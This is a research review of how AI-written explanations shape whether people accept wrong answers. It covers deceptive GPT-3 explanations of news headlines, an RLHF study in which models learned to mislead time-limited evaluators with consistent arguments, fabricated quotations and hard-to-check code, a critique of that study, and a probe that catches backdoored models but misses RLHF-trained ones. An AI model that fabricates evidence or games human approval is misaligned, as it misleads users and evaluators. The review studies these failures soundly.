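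Every answer in these experiments came with a rationale, so the experiments measure the effect of having an AI's answer available rather than the effect of explaining it. Answers without rationales might have produced much the same result, since most of the overreliance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was present even without explanations. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident text makes people less wary. Their evidence supports low effort as a cause of overreliance, but the role of fluency is an inference because they did not vary how fluent the text was.

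### Agreement first

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. An example is "All birds lay eggs, and ducks lay eggs, so ducks are birds." The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't prove it, since crocodiles also lay eggs. Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that the bias increases when people have to respond quickly.

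In the experiments in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, people also judged a neuroscience study sound when its result fitted their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it did not.

If readers treat a chatbot's explanations in the same way, they may credit an explanation for reaching a conclusion they already held. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but their results provide slight evidence against it. The assistant's wrong answers usually matched what people already believed, so readers who judged the reasoning mainly by its conclusion should have preferred the justifications for wrong answers. Participants rated them about the same as those for right answers.

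Explanations also raised agreement with the right answers, even though these usually contradicted what people believed. Already agreeing with a conclusion therefore can't fully explain why people found the explanations convincing. It may still contribute, because the explanations of wrong answers may have been weaker arguments. If they were, the equal ratings would mean that people were lenient towards a conclusion they liked.

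### Telling the mechanisms apart

Isolating a mechanism means changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. The experiments with language-model text described above come close to this to varying degrees:

| Mechanism | What would isolate it | Closest test with language-model text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same argument with and without padding | Steyvers and colleagues varied length and detail together |
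| Presence of a reason | An empty reason compared with no reason | Steyvers and colleagues compared short, genuine reasons with none; Lukassen and colleagues tested empty text on models, not people |
| Fluency | The same argument in smooth and clumsy wording | Not varied |
| Low effort | The same answers with different incentives to check them | Shaw and Nave varied payment and feedback together |
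| Agreement with the conclusion | Equally good arguments for conclusions that the reader believes and disbelieves | Indirect evidence from the questions that Kim and colleagues chose |

Several mechanisms may operate at once. A long explanation gives more detail, takes more effort to check and may make users feel they understand more, so Steyvers and colleagues' result fits more than one row.

The same problem arises with advice in general. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, although the advice was almost always wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. They may have trusted the AI, or felt they had less to lose by answering once an answer was available, or the fluent text may have suppressed the doubt that would normally make them pause. The study could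 not determine which of these was the cause.

Shorter explanations should reduce overreliance if length itself persuades people. But if any reason at all is enough to persuade them, shortening explanations will do little, and people will need some incentive or help to check the reasons they are given.

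## Can models be trained or told to explain wrong answers convincingly?

A model may make a mistake and then defend it, as ChatGPT did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Someone may also instruct it to argue for a falsehood, for instance to spread propaganda. Training can unintentionally have a similar effect. If developers reward answers that people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers because the reasons sound good, the model may learn to give reasons that sound good.

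### Explanations written to deceive

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both correct and incorrect labels, and learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

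The researchers produced the explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…", using the wrong verdict for deceptive explanations. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these by how closely they stuck to the headline and how little they repeated themselves, then checked the facts and logic of the best ones. They kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

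These are the average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's regression:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People who saw only wrong labels still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but those who also saw deceptive explanations found the false ones more believable. The explanations moved ratings a further 0.25 points towards the wrong verdict on both kinds of headline. (The paper gives 0.72 for true headlines, but that is only one term of the regression, and including the related terms reduces it to 0.25.) Replacing a right label with a wrong one had a larger effect, moving ratings by 0.71 points on false headlines and 1.01 on true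 ones.

The researchers also tested 610 people on trivia statements. Wrong labels had an even larger effect there, and adding explanations did not significantly increase it. The added effect of a deceptive explanation therefore depends on the material, even when the model and procedure are the same.

The paper's title refers to another comparison, in which people revised their ratings more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as false news does. A simpler possibility is that an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves little to revise, while a reader who started out right has a long way to move towards a wrong verdict. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison,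 and it doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to argue for.

### Logic and self-confidence

Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Suppose the verdict is that a mayor has resigned. The explanation "Because the whole council resigned, and the mayor sits on it" would be valid, even if the council never resigned. "Because voters were unhappy with her" would be invalid, since unpopular mayors often stay in office.

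People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Based on the coefficients, the difference was about 0.23 points, nearly as large as the effect of adding a deceptive explanation. Some readers apparently noticed that the reasons did not support the verdict. The paper concludes that validity matters for false headlines and makes no significant difference for true ones. But going by the appendix, the p-value it cites for true headlines, 0.13, tests whether the effect of validity differs between true and false headlines, so the study does not establish that it does.

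Checking the logic is also a limited defence, because a valid argument can start from an invented fact. Someone who checks only whether the conclusion follows will accept the argument.

The researchers' own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), reports that misleading reasoning sometimes had more influence on people who were confident in their knowledge. On false headlines, deceptive explanations did have a larger effect on people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable (p = 0.02), but these people did not end up believing the headlines more than others did. When they saw only a wrong label, they believed false headlines less than others did, by 0.16 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. With a deceptive explanation, that difference shrank to 0.05 points.

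Even this may overstate the role of knowledge, because participants rated their knowledge of a topic after seeing the AI's feedback, and a persuasive explanation could have made them feel better informed. A short test of people's ability to resist a tempting first answer did not predict who would resist the deceptive explanations.

### False reasons for a suggestion

A model can also give a false reason for a suggestion. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the suggestions in 11 styles. Some suggestions had no explanation, some had one before or after the headline, and in two styles the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation.

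Participants first rated each response by itself. Their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the styles (p = 0.60). When they then ranked groups of responses side by side by trustworthiness, they placed the deliberately false explanations below the genuine ones and ranked explanations given after the headline highest.

Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the single ratings are closer to ordinary use. Those ratings suggest that people who see a false explanation alone may not become suspicious, but they don't show that people trust false and genuine explanations equally. Sharma and colleagues also measured only what people said about their trust. A headline has no right answer to accept or reject, so the study can't measure overreliance.

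The researchers did not check whether the "genuine" explanations were faithful, which would have required testing the models themselves. They assumed that a model described its reasoning accurately unless they had told it to lie. Readers could not see how the model had chosen a headline either, so when they ranked the false explanations lower, they were probably reacting to reasons that fitted the headline badly. An unfaithful explanation that fitted the headline well might have ranked higher.

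### How approval becomes a training target

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People judge a large number of the model's answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the usual forms of judgement: a yes or no, a ranking of several answers, or a written comment.
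2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every new answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the first model so that it produces high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

Correctness affects this process only to the extent that the judges recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the correct answers developers want, the opinions they can collect from people with limited time, and the automatic imitation of those opinions that they train on. A model can improve on the last two without giving more correct answers.

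A little algebra shows how. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Then:

approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Training can raise approval, the share of answers people accept, by making the model right more often, or by getting people to accept more of its right answers or more of its wrong ones. In an invented example, the model is right half the time, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so approval is 55%. If the model learns to argue better for its wrong answers and people accept 65% of them, approval rises to 67.5% with no change in accuracy. To reach 67.5% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 92% of the time.

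The formula also shows how much training rewards accuracy. If p rises by one percentage point, approval rises by H − F percentage points, here 0.3. A judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones accepts both equally often, so H − F is zero, more right answers don't raise approval, and training can reward only persuasion.

The judges' preferences determine which kinds of persuasion training rewards. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. A model can learn to persuade in these ways without intending to deceive, because training only needs to make the kinds of text that judges prefer more frequent.

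### An experiment from 2024

To test whether this happens, Wen and colleagues had people judge work that small, long-outdated models produced before and after RLHF.

In the first task, a version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the program and try their own tests.

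The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human judges, who in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests.

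| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators did not become careless after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

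Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers sometimes supported one option at the start and the other at the end, or included made-up evidence unrelated to the conclusion. After RLHF, the wrong answers were consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One answer about open-access publishing included made-up quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

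After training, the model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but an evaluator found the mistake in it because the code was clearly laid out.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". These results suggest that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

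### How much of the result survives?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that much of the effect measured in this experiment may come from major bugs in the set-up.

Chandna and colleagues found in the code that the reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, they estimated that 86 to 88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model had almost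 no way to raise the formula's p, and this reward model would have given it almost no reward for doing so.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the whole passage.

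According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was intentional, since real judges often can't check everything. But the original paper presented its procedure as standard practice and did not mention these limits. A developer who knew that the reward model couldn't see the evidence would probably try to fix that.

The critique has gaps too. It reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody measured whether people found those more convincing after the training. In the programming task, which was not rerun, the shortening was less severe, affecting roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

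These results show only that a model trained against a judge that cannot check its answers can become more convincing to people who have the evidence in front of them but little time. The passages ran to nearly 4,000 words, more than most people can read in three minutes. The increases of 18 to 24 points are weak evidence of how much more persuasive training makes an ordinary commercial chatbot.

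The later paper *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general mechanism with different measures, comparing a model before and after RLHF. After the training, evaluators gave more than 80% of the responses the top rating, a 48% increase. The responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On questions about politics, these four increases ranged from 4.1% to 9.8%. These figures don't measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

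In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models directly for changing people's beliefs. This substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, which came partly from deception and partly from the model's ordinary tendency to make things up. Telling the model which strategies to use, starting from a better model and including acceptable conduct in the reward could together improve both conduct and persuasiveness. These results come from a task where persuasion is the goal, and they do not show whether the same remedies would make a chatbot's ordinary wrong answers easier to reject.

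### From instructed deception to ordinary errors

The deceptive explanations in the headline experiment are more like ordinary wrong explanations than their name suggests. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3 a wrong verdict and had it supply the reasons, much as Kim and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In both experiments, the deception came from the researchers' choice of verdict, and the model just completed the text. Readers can't see that choice, so they have no obvious reason to react differently to deceptive explanations than to ordinary wrong ones.

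For ordinary errors, the effect may still be larger or smaller than 0.25 points. Danry and colleagues selected explanations that stayed on topic and made sense, to test deception at its best. A model's unselected mistakes include explanations that contradict themselves or miss the point, which should persuade fewer people. But models tend to make mistakes on difficult questions, where readers are less likely to know the answer. GPT-3 is also an old model, and a newer one could probably argue more convincingly for the same false headline.

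Methods for detecting deception carry over less well to models trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. A probe recognised flawed programs almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) when other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programming model.

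The deliberately corrupted model had learned to respond to a specific signal, which may have left a recognisable pattern in its internal activity. A model that is simply mistaken may have no such pattern, because nothing in it marks the answer as wrong. A monitor that detects when models follow an instruction to deceive could therefore miss both honest mistakes and the persuasive errors that training for approval encourages.

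## Do contradictions in an explanation help users catch errors?

Readers who don't know a subject usually can't tell a wrong explanation from a right one, but they can notice when an explanation contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues define an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true at the same time. In their preliminary study, a participant received a single ChatGPT response containing two incompatible claims, that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice.

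An inconsistency between responses arises when a model answers the same question differently a second time, or changes its answer when the user objects. Another participant asked whether Tesla launched its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT first said the car launched in 2008, and later said 2006. The participant noticed, checked the individual facts in three more rounds of questions, and got the right answer. Users are less likely to see this kind of inconsistency, because those who ask only once never get the other answer.

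Chatbots contradict themselves in ordinary use. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classifies students' conversations with ChatGPT, has a category for wrong or self-contradictory answers and notes that students often catch them, but gives no rate. *Study*, a University of Arizona news release about chatbots under pressure from misinformed users, describes models that alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement in one conversation.

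### The population of Brazil

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Its explanation then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Two thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, which is some 74 million more than Brazil's population. A user who didn't already know either figure can still see that the figures don't support the answer.

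The researchers had not planned this. They compared every pair of statements in each explanation and found inconsistencies in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. One claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Another claimed that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't.

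This is how people responded to Theta's wrong answers. The last column is the average of the results with and without links to sources.

| | Inconsistent explanation | Consistent explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 155 | 461 | 616 |
| Agreed with the wrong answer | 69.7% | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| Gave the right answer | 30.3% | 16.7% | 26.8% |

People agreed with the wrong answer less often when its explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent (p = 0.002). But they agreed about as often as when there was no explanation, and the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The contradiction seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without making people more sceptical than they would have been of the answer alone. They still rated the inconsistent explanations 5.13 out of 7, only slightly below the 5.59 for consistent ones.

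This evidence is weak because nobody assigned the inconsistencies at random. The table compares three questions with nine others, and the three may have been easier. Anyone who remembered echidnas, for example, could reject the answer about mammals without noticing the contradiction. The column for bare answers doesn't show whether the three were easier, because it covers all 12 questions. A better test would give some people a consistent explanation and others an inconsistent one for the same wrong answer.

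Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about 70% of people still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, since the responses were under 180 words and required no special knowledge. The experiment did not measure who noticed, so the 70% may include people who saw the contradiction and accepted the answer anyway. Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. One of them had worked out that Brazil's share was "closer to 50%".

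### Why people rejected wrong explanations

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions accounted for 40.7% of the reasons people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation. In one case, participants checked a floridly worded claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx. A participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

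The 40.7% covers only correct rejections, so it doesn't show how many people missed a contradiction. Participants rejected only 35% of the wrong verdicts, roughly 25 in all, and about ten of those rejections were because of a contradiction. When another group could also read the Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had used, contradictions accounted for 15.9% of the reasons for correct rejections and the passages for 63.5%. People may look for contradictions mainly when they have nothing else to check an answer against.

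### Flaws planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided relying on the contradictions that a model happened to produce. They took 400 moral situations, each consisting of a picture and a short description, from a collection that labels them acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict, and the researchers had both models and people check it for flaws. They kept some of these reasoning chains clean and planted one of three errors in the others:

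- For an omission, they removed a step that the verdict depended on.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. In an invented example, the reasoning might first describe a man as helping a neighbour with her shopping and later state that he is not helping anyone.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

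Each of 800 American crowdworkers saw one situation with one chain of reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Every situation appeared once with the verdict that matched its label and once with the opposite. The table lists these as right and wrong, although the labels reflect what most annotators thought rather than a moral fact.

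| Reasoning | Reported an error, all verdicts | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Readers found contradictions and hallucinations much more often than omissions. Their d', a signal-detection measure of how well they distinguished flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, was 1.51 for contradictions, 1.44 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. Park and colleagues point out that a contradiction is in the text, while finding an omission requires the reader to notice that something is missing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating.

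Probably fewer than 69% of people would notice the contradiction in everyday use, because the researchers asked participants directly whether there was an error. The researchers argue that a quick yes-or-no question is close to the way people skim explanations, but asking it also hints that there may be an error, which chatbots don't normally do.

A contradiction lowered average agreement with right verdicts by 1.24 points and with wrong verdicts by only 0.09. Agreement with wrong verdicts was already low, so it had less room to fall. Still, the planted contradictions made people's agreement a poorer guide to which verdicts were right. This makes sense because the researchers added contradictions to the reasoning for right and wrong verdicts alike, and a contradiction can help people reject wrong answers only if it occurs more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

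The explanations that Kim and colleagues used fit that condition, since all three inconsistencies were in explanations of wrong answers. But if three inconsistencies were distributed at random among the 24 explanations, all three would fall on wrong answers about one time in nine. A model might plausibly contradict itself more when it argues for a false answer, because true facts conflict with that answer, but three cases are too few to establish this.

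### Agreeing with the verdict and missing the flaw

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning (r = −0.29), and the correlation with trust was stronger (r = −0.45). Among those who saw flawed reasoning, people who missed the flaw rated their agreement 4.08 and their trust 3.12, close to the ratings for clean reasoning (4.21 and 3.23). People who reported an error gave much lower ratings, 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

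Park and colleagues write that users often overlook flaws in the reasoning when they agree with the outcome. They acknowledge that their findings don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention. People may agree less because they found an error, or they may dislike the outcome and assume the reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

The results for clean reasoning support this last possibility. When the reasoning contained no planted contradiction, 4% of readers still reported an error if the verdict was right, compared with 27% if it was wrong. Readers also reported more of the planted contradictions when the verdict was wrong (82%) than when it was right (55%). But d' for contradictions was 1.53 with wrong verdicts and 1.88 with right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong verdicts apparently made people more willing to report an error but no better at detecting one.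 Some of the 27% may have been justified, however, because a reader can reasonably call a mistaken moral premise an error even when every step follows from it.

Park and colleagues also counted how often readers missed the flaw and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of hallucinations. The paper's appendix reports rates for omissions of 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which cannot average 27.5%, but omissions have by far the highest rate in both sets of figures.

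### Confident and cautious wording

The same experiment varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Cautious versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones "definitely" and "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cautious chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had a significant overall effect on error reporting, although the cautious and neutral versions differed little. It had no significant effect on agreement or trust. By contrast, in the earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where the model stated outright how sure it was, "I am sure" made people more confident in an answer.

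Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. They describe the percentages as averages over the three kinds of error, but those averages would have to be around 58%, higher than any of the three figures. The percentages therefore seem to include clean reasoning, where reporting an error is a mistake. Some of the drop under confident wording may be fewer false alarms, so the averages alone can't show how much worse readers became at finding real flaws. The paper reports that the effect was largest for omissions.

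### Several answers to one question

Users can look for inconsistencies between responses by asking a model the same question again. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, some people became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer, and others became more confident when it gave the same answer several times. Consistent answers are only partly reassuring, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

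Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested the effect of showing several answers at once, using text from GPT-3.5 as of September 2023. They first collected 60 pairs of responses by repeating a question, rephrasing it or asking whether the first answer was correct. They sorted the differences into five types: different main answers, or the same answer with different details, more details, fuller details or just different wording. Different wording was the most common. Only different main answers are clearly contradictions in Kim and colleagues' sense.

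In one experiment, 252 people answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" They then read one, two or three AI-generated passages and answered the question again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. They also scored higher on a comprehension test, but only after a statistical adjustment for factors such as the share of correct passages. This benefit was significant with two passages but not with three. One of the test's three questions asked for the country, so the score partly measured whether people ended up with the right answer.

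The people who had first named a different country from the AI are more informative about reliance. If they read one passage, or several that agreed, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer. If they read three passages that split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Disagreement therefore made people less willing to follow the AI, but it did not help them judge when to follow it:

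| | Switched when the AI's answer was right | Switched when the AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Three passages that disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

The groups are small and everyone answered the same question, so the table doesn't rule out a modest improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones. Participants' comments suggest why such an improvement might be hard to achieve. Some chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent", or the one that fitted what they already knew. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

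Si and colleagues found a more useful comparison by accident. They gave one group a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT had to argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. Sometimes both arguments supported the same conclusion. One claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000. ChatGPT's argument for the claim began by calling it true, but a participant noticed that both arguments mentioned more than one sled. This kind of agreement made up 26.9% of the reasons people gave for their decisions. It may be better evidence than repetition, because ChatGPT was told to argue both sides and failed to make a case for one.

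### Highlighting contradictions automatically

Since many readers overlook contradictions, Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight them, but they did not test this. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested colour-coded highlighting in a search tool based on a language model and found that it helped users detect errors and make more accurate decisions. But they designed the highlighting to show uncertainty, and a model can assign high confidence to two statements that contradict each other.

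KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that prompts users to check a response sentence by sentence, without telling them which sentences are wrong. In a study with 16 people, the tool significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than automated verdicts. The errors in the study were hallucinations, though similar prompts might also help readers notice contradictions.

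Models are fairly good at finding contradictions. Park and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same question about errors that they had asked people. The models detected 70 to 94% of the contradictions and 30 to 68% of the omissions. In a separate test, a more detailed prompt that defined the three kinds of error raised detection of contradictions to 98%, with false alarms on 20% of the reasoning chains that had no errors.

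Those false alarms would be a problem in a real product. If 50 out of 1,000 explanations contained a contradiction, a checker with these rates would flag 49 of them and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one warning in five would be correct. Users might learn to ignore the warnings, or start rejecting right answers. A tool that looked only for contradictions might do better, since the 20% covers false alarms about any kind of error.

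### Why the cue may weaken

Readers can use contradictions to catch errors only if models keep producing them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more consistent, which may partly explain why people then approved more of them.

Newer models still make reasoning errors, but these are harder for readers to see. Park and colleagues examined reasoning by the six models and found that omissions were the most common error. The paper reports omissions in 56 to 68% of the reasoning chains, but this is probably a percentage of the errors, since only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains had an error of any kind.

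Contradictions therefore seem likely to become a less useful cue as models write more coherent text. This is an inference, because these studies did not compare how often older and newer models contradict themselves when they are wrong. If it is correct, readers with no other way to check an answer, like the participants who had only ChatGPT's explanation, will lose the most.

A longer text may still contain contradictions, since it has more room for two statements to conflict. But those statements may be far apart, and Kim and colleagues warn that an inconsistency may have little or no effect when a long, complex or specialised response makes it hard to detect.

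## Does showing the reasoning trace change what users accept?

A reader may catch a contradiction in a chain of thought and still find the rest persuasive. To find out whether a trace helps or harms overall, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the answer. Park and colleagues showed every participant a chain of thought, so they couldn't make this comparison. Palod and colleagues included a group that saw only answers, and used a reasoning model's raw traces.

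### Exam problems with answers from DeepSeek R1

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant judged R1's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four problems were the same for everyone, so that differences between groups would not come only from some people getting easier problems. The other four were chosen at random for each person.

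Participants first read the problem and said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know gave their own answer. Everyone then saw R1's answer, with whatever text their group received, and decided whether it was correct.

In one problem, R1 had to evaluate an integral and correctly chose π²/4 − 2 from four options. Its trace states a rule for integrals of this type, followed by the question "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and a second derivation of the rule. The rest of the trace contains the calculation, the choice of option, another check of the conditions, and a discussion of how to format the reply. The summary names the rule but replaces most of the working with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader could check the calculation only in the trace.

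### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

The published acceptance rates are enough to calculate discrimination, d', and bias, c, for each group:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
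| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw only the answers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, as the researchers intended. With the trace, people accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often and wrong answers about as often as without it.

This doesn't match the claim in the paper's abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". The trace raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 64.5%, but only because users accepted more of the right answers. The claim fits post-hoc explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6.

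Palod and colleagues also state in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, though, false trust was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for post-hoc explanations. They acknowledge in a footnote that the answer-only group did worst, and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without help. But they set out to study people in that situation, so their explanation is no reason to disregard the comparison.

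The paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only text that made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. The summary also did both, but it raised rejection of wrong answers by only 3.2 points.

The trace shifted users towards accepting answers, with c falling from −0.18 to −0.39, but this is about as much as one would expect if it had made only the right answers more convincing. The measure c is the user's cut-off for accepting an answer, relative to the midpoint between right and wrong answers. If a text makes right answers look better and leaves wrong ones unchanged, the midpoint rises while the cut-off stays the same, so c falls by half the rise in d'. For the trace, half the rise in d' was 0.21, which nearly matches the fall in c. For post-hoc explanations, c fell by 0.24 but half the rise in d' was only 0.14, so part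 of that shift was a push towards accepting wrong answers too.

### Sample size and significance

Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements. The paper reports 25 people in every group, but the rates for the answer-only and two-sided groups match 96 judgements, or 24 people. The accuracy figures also differ slightly between its tables. The rise in d' from 0.16 to 0.57 is about 1.6 times what chance alone would typically produce if the judgements were independent, so it could be noise.

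The increase in acceptance of right answers is more certain. It is about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison made. For wrong answers, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point fall in acceptance to a 14-point rise. The experiment found no sign that traces increase overreliance, but it could easily have missed a ten-point increase.

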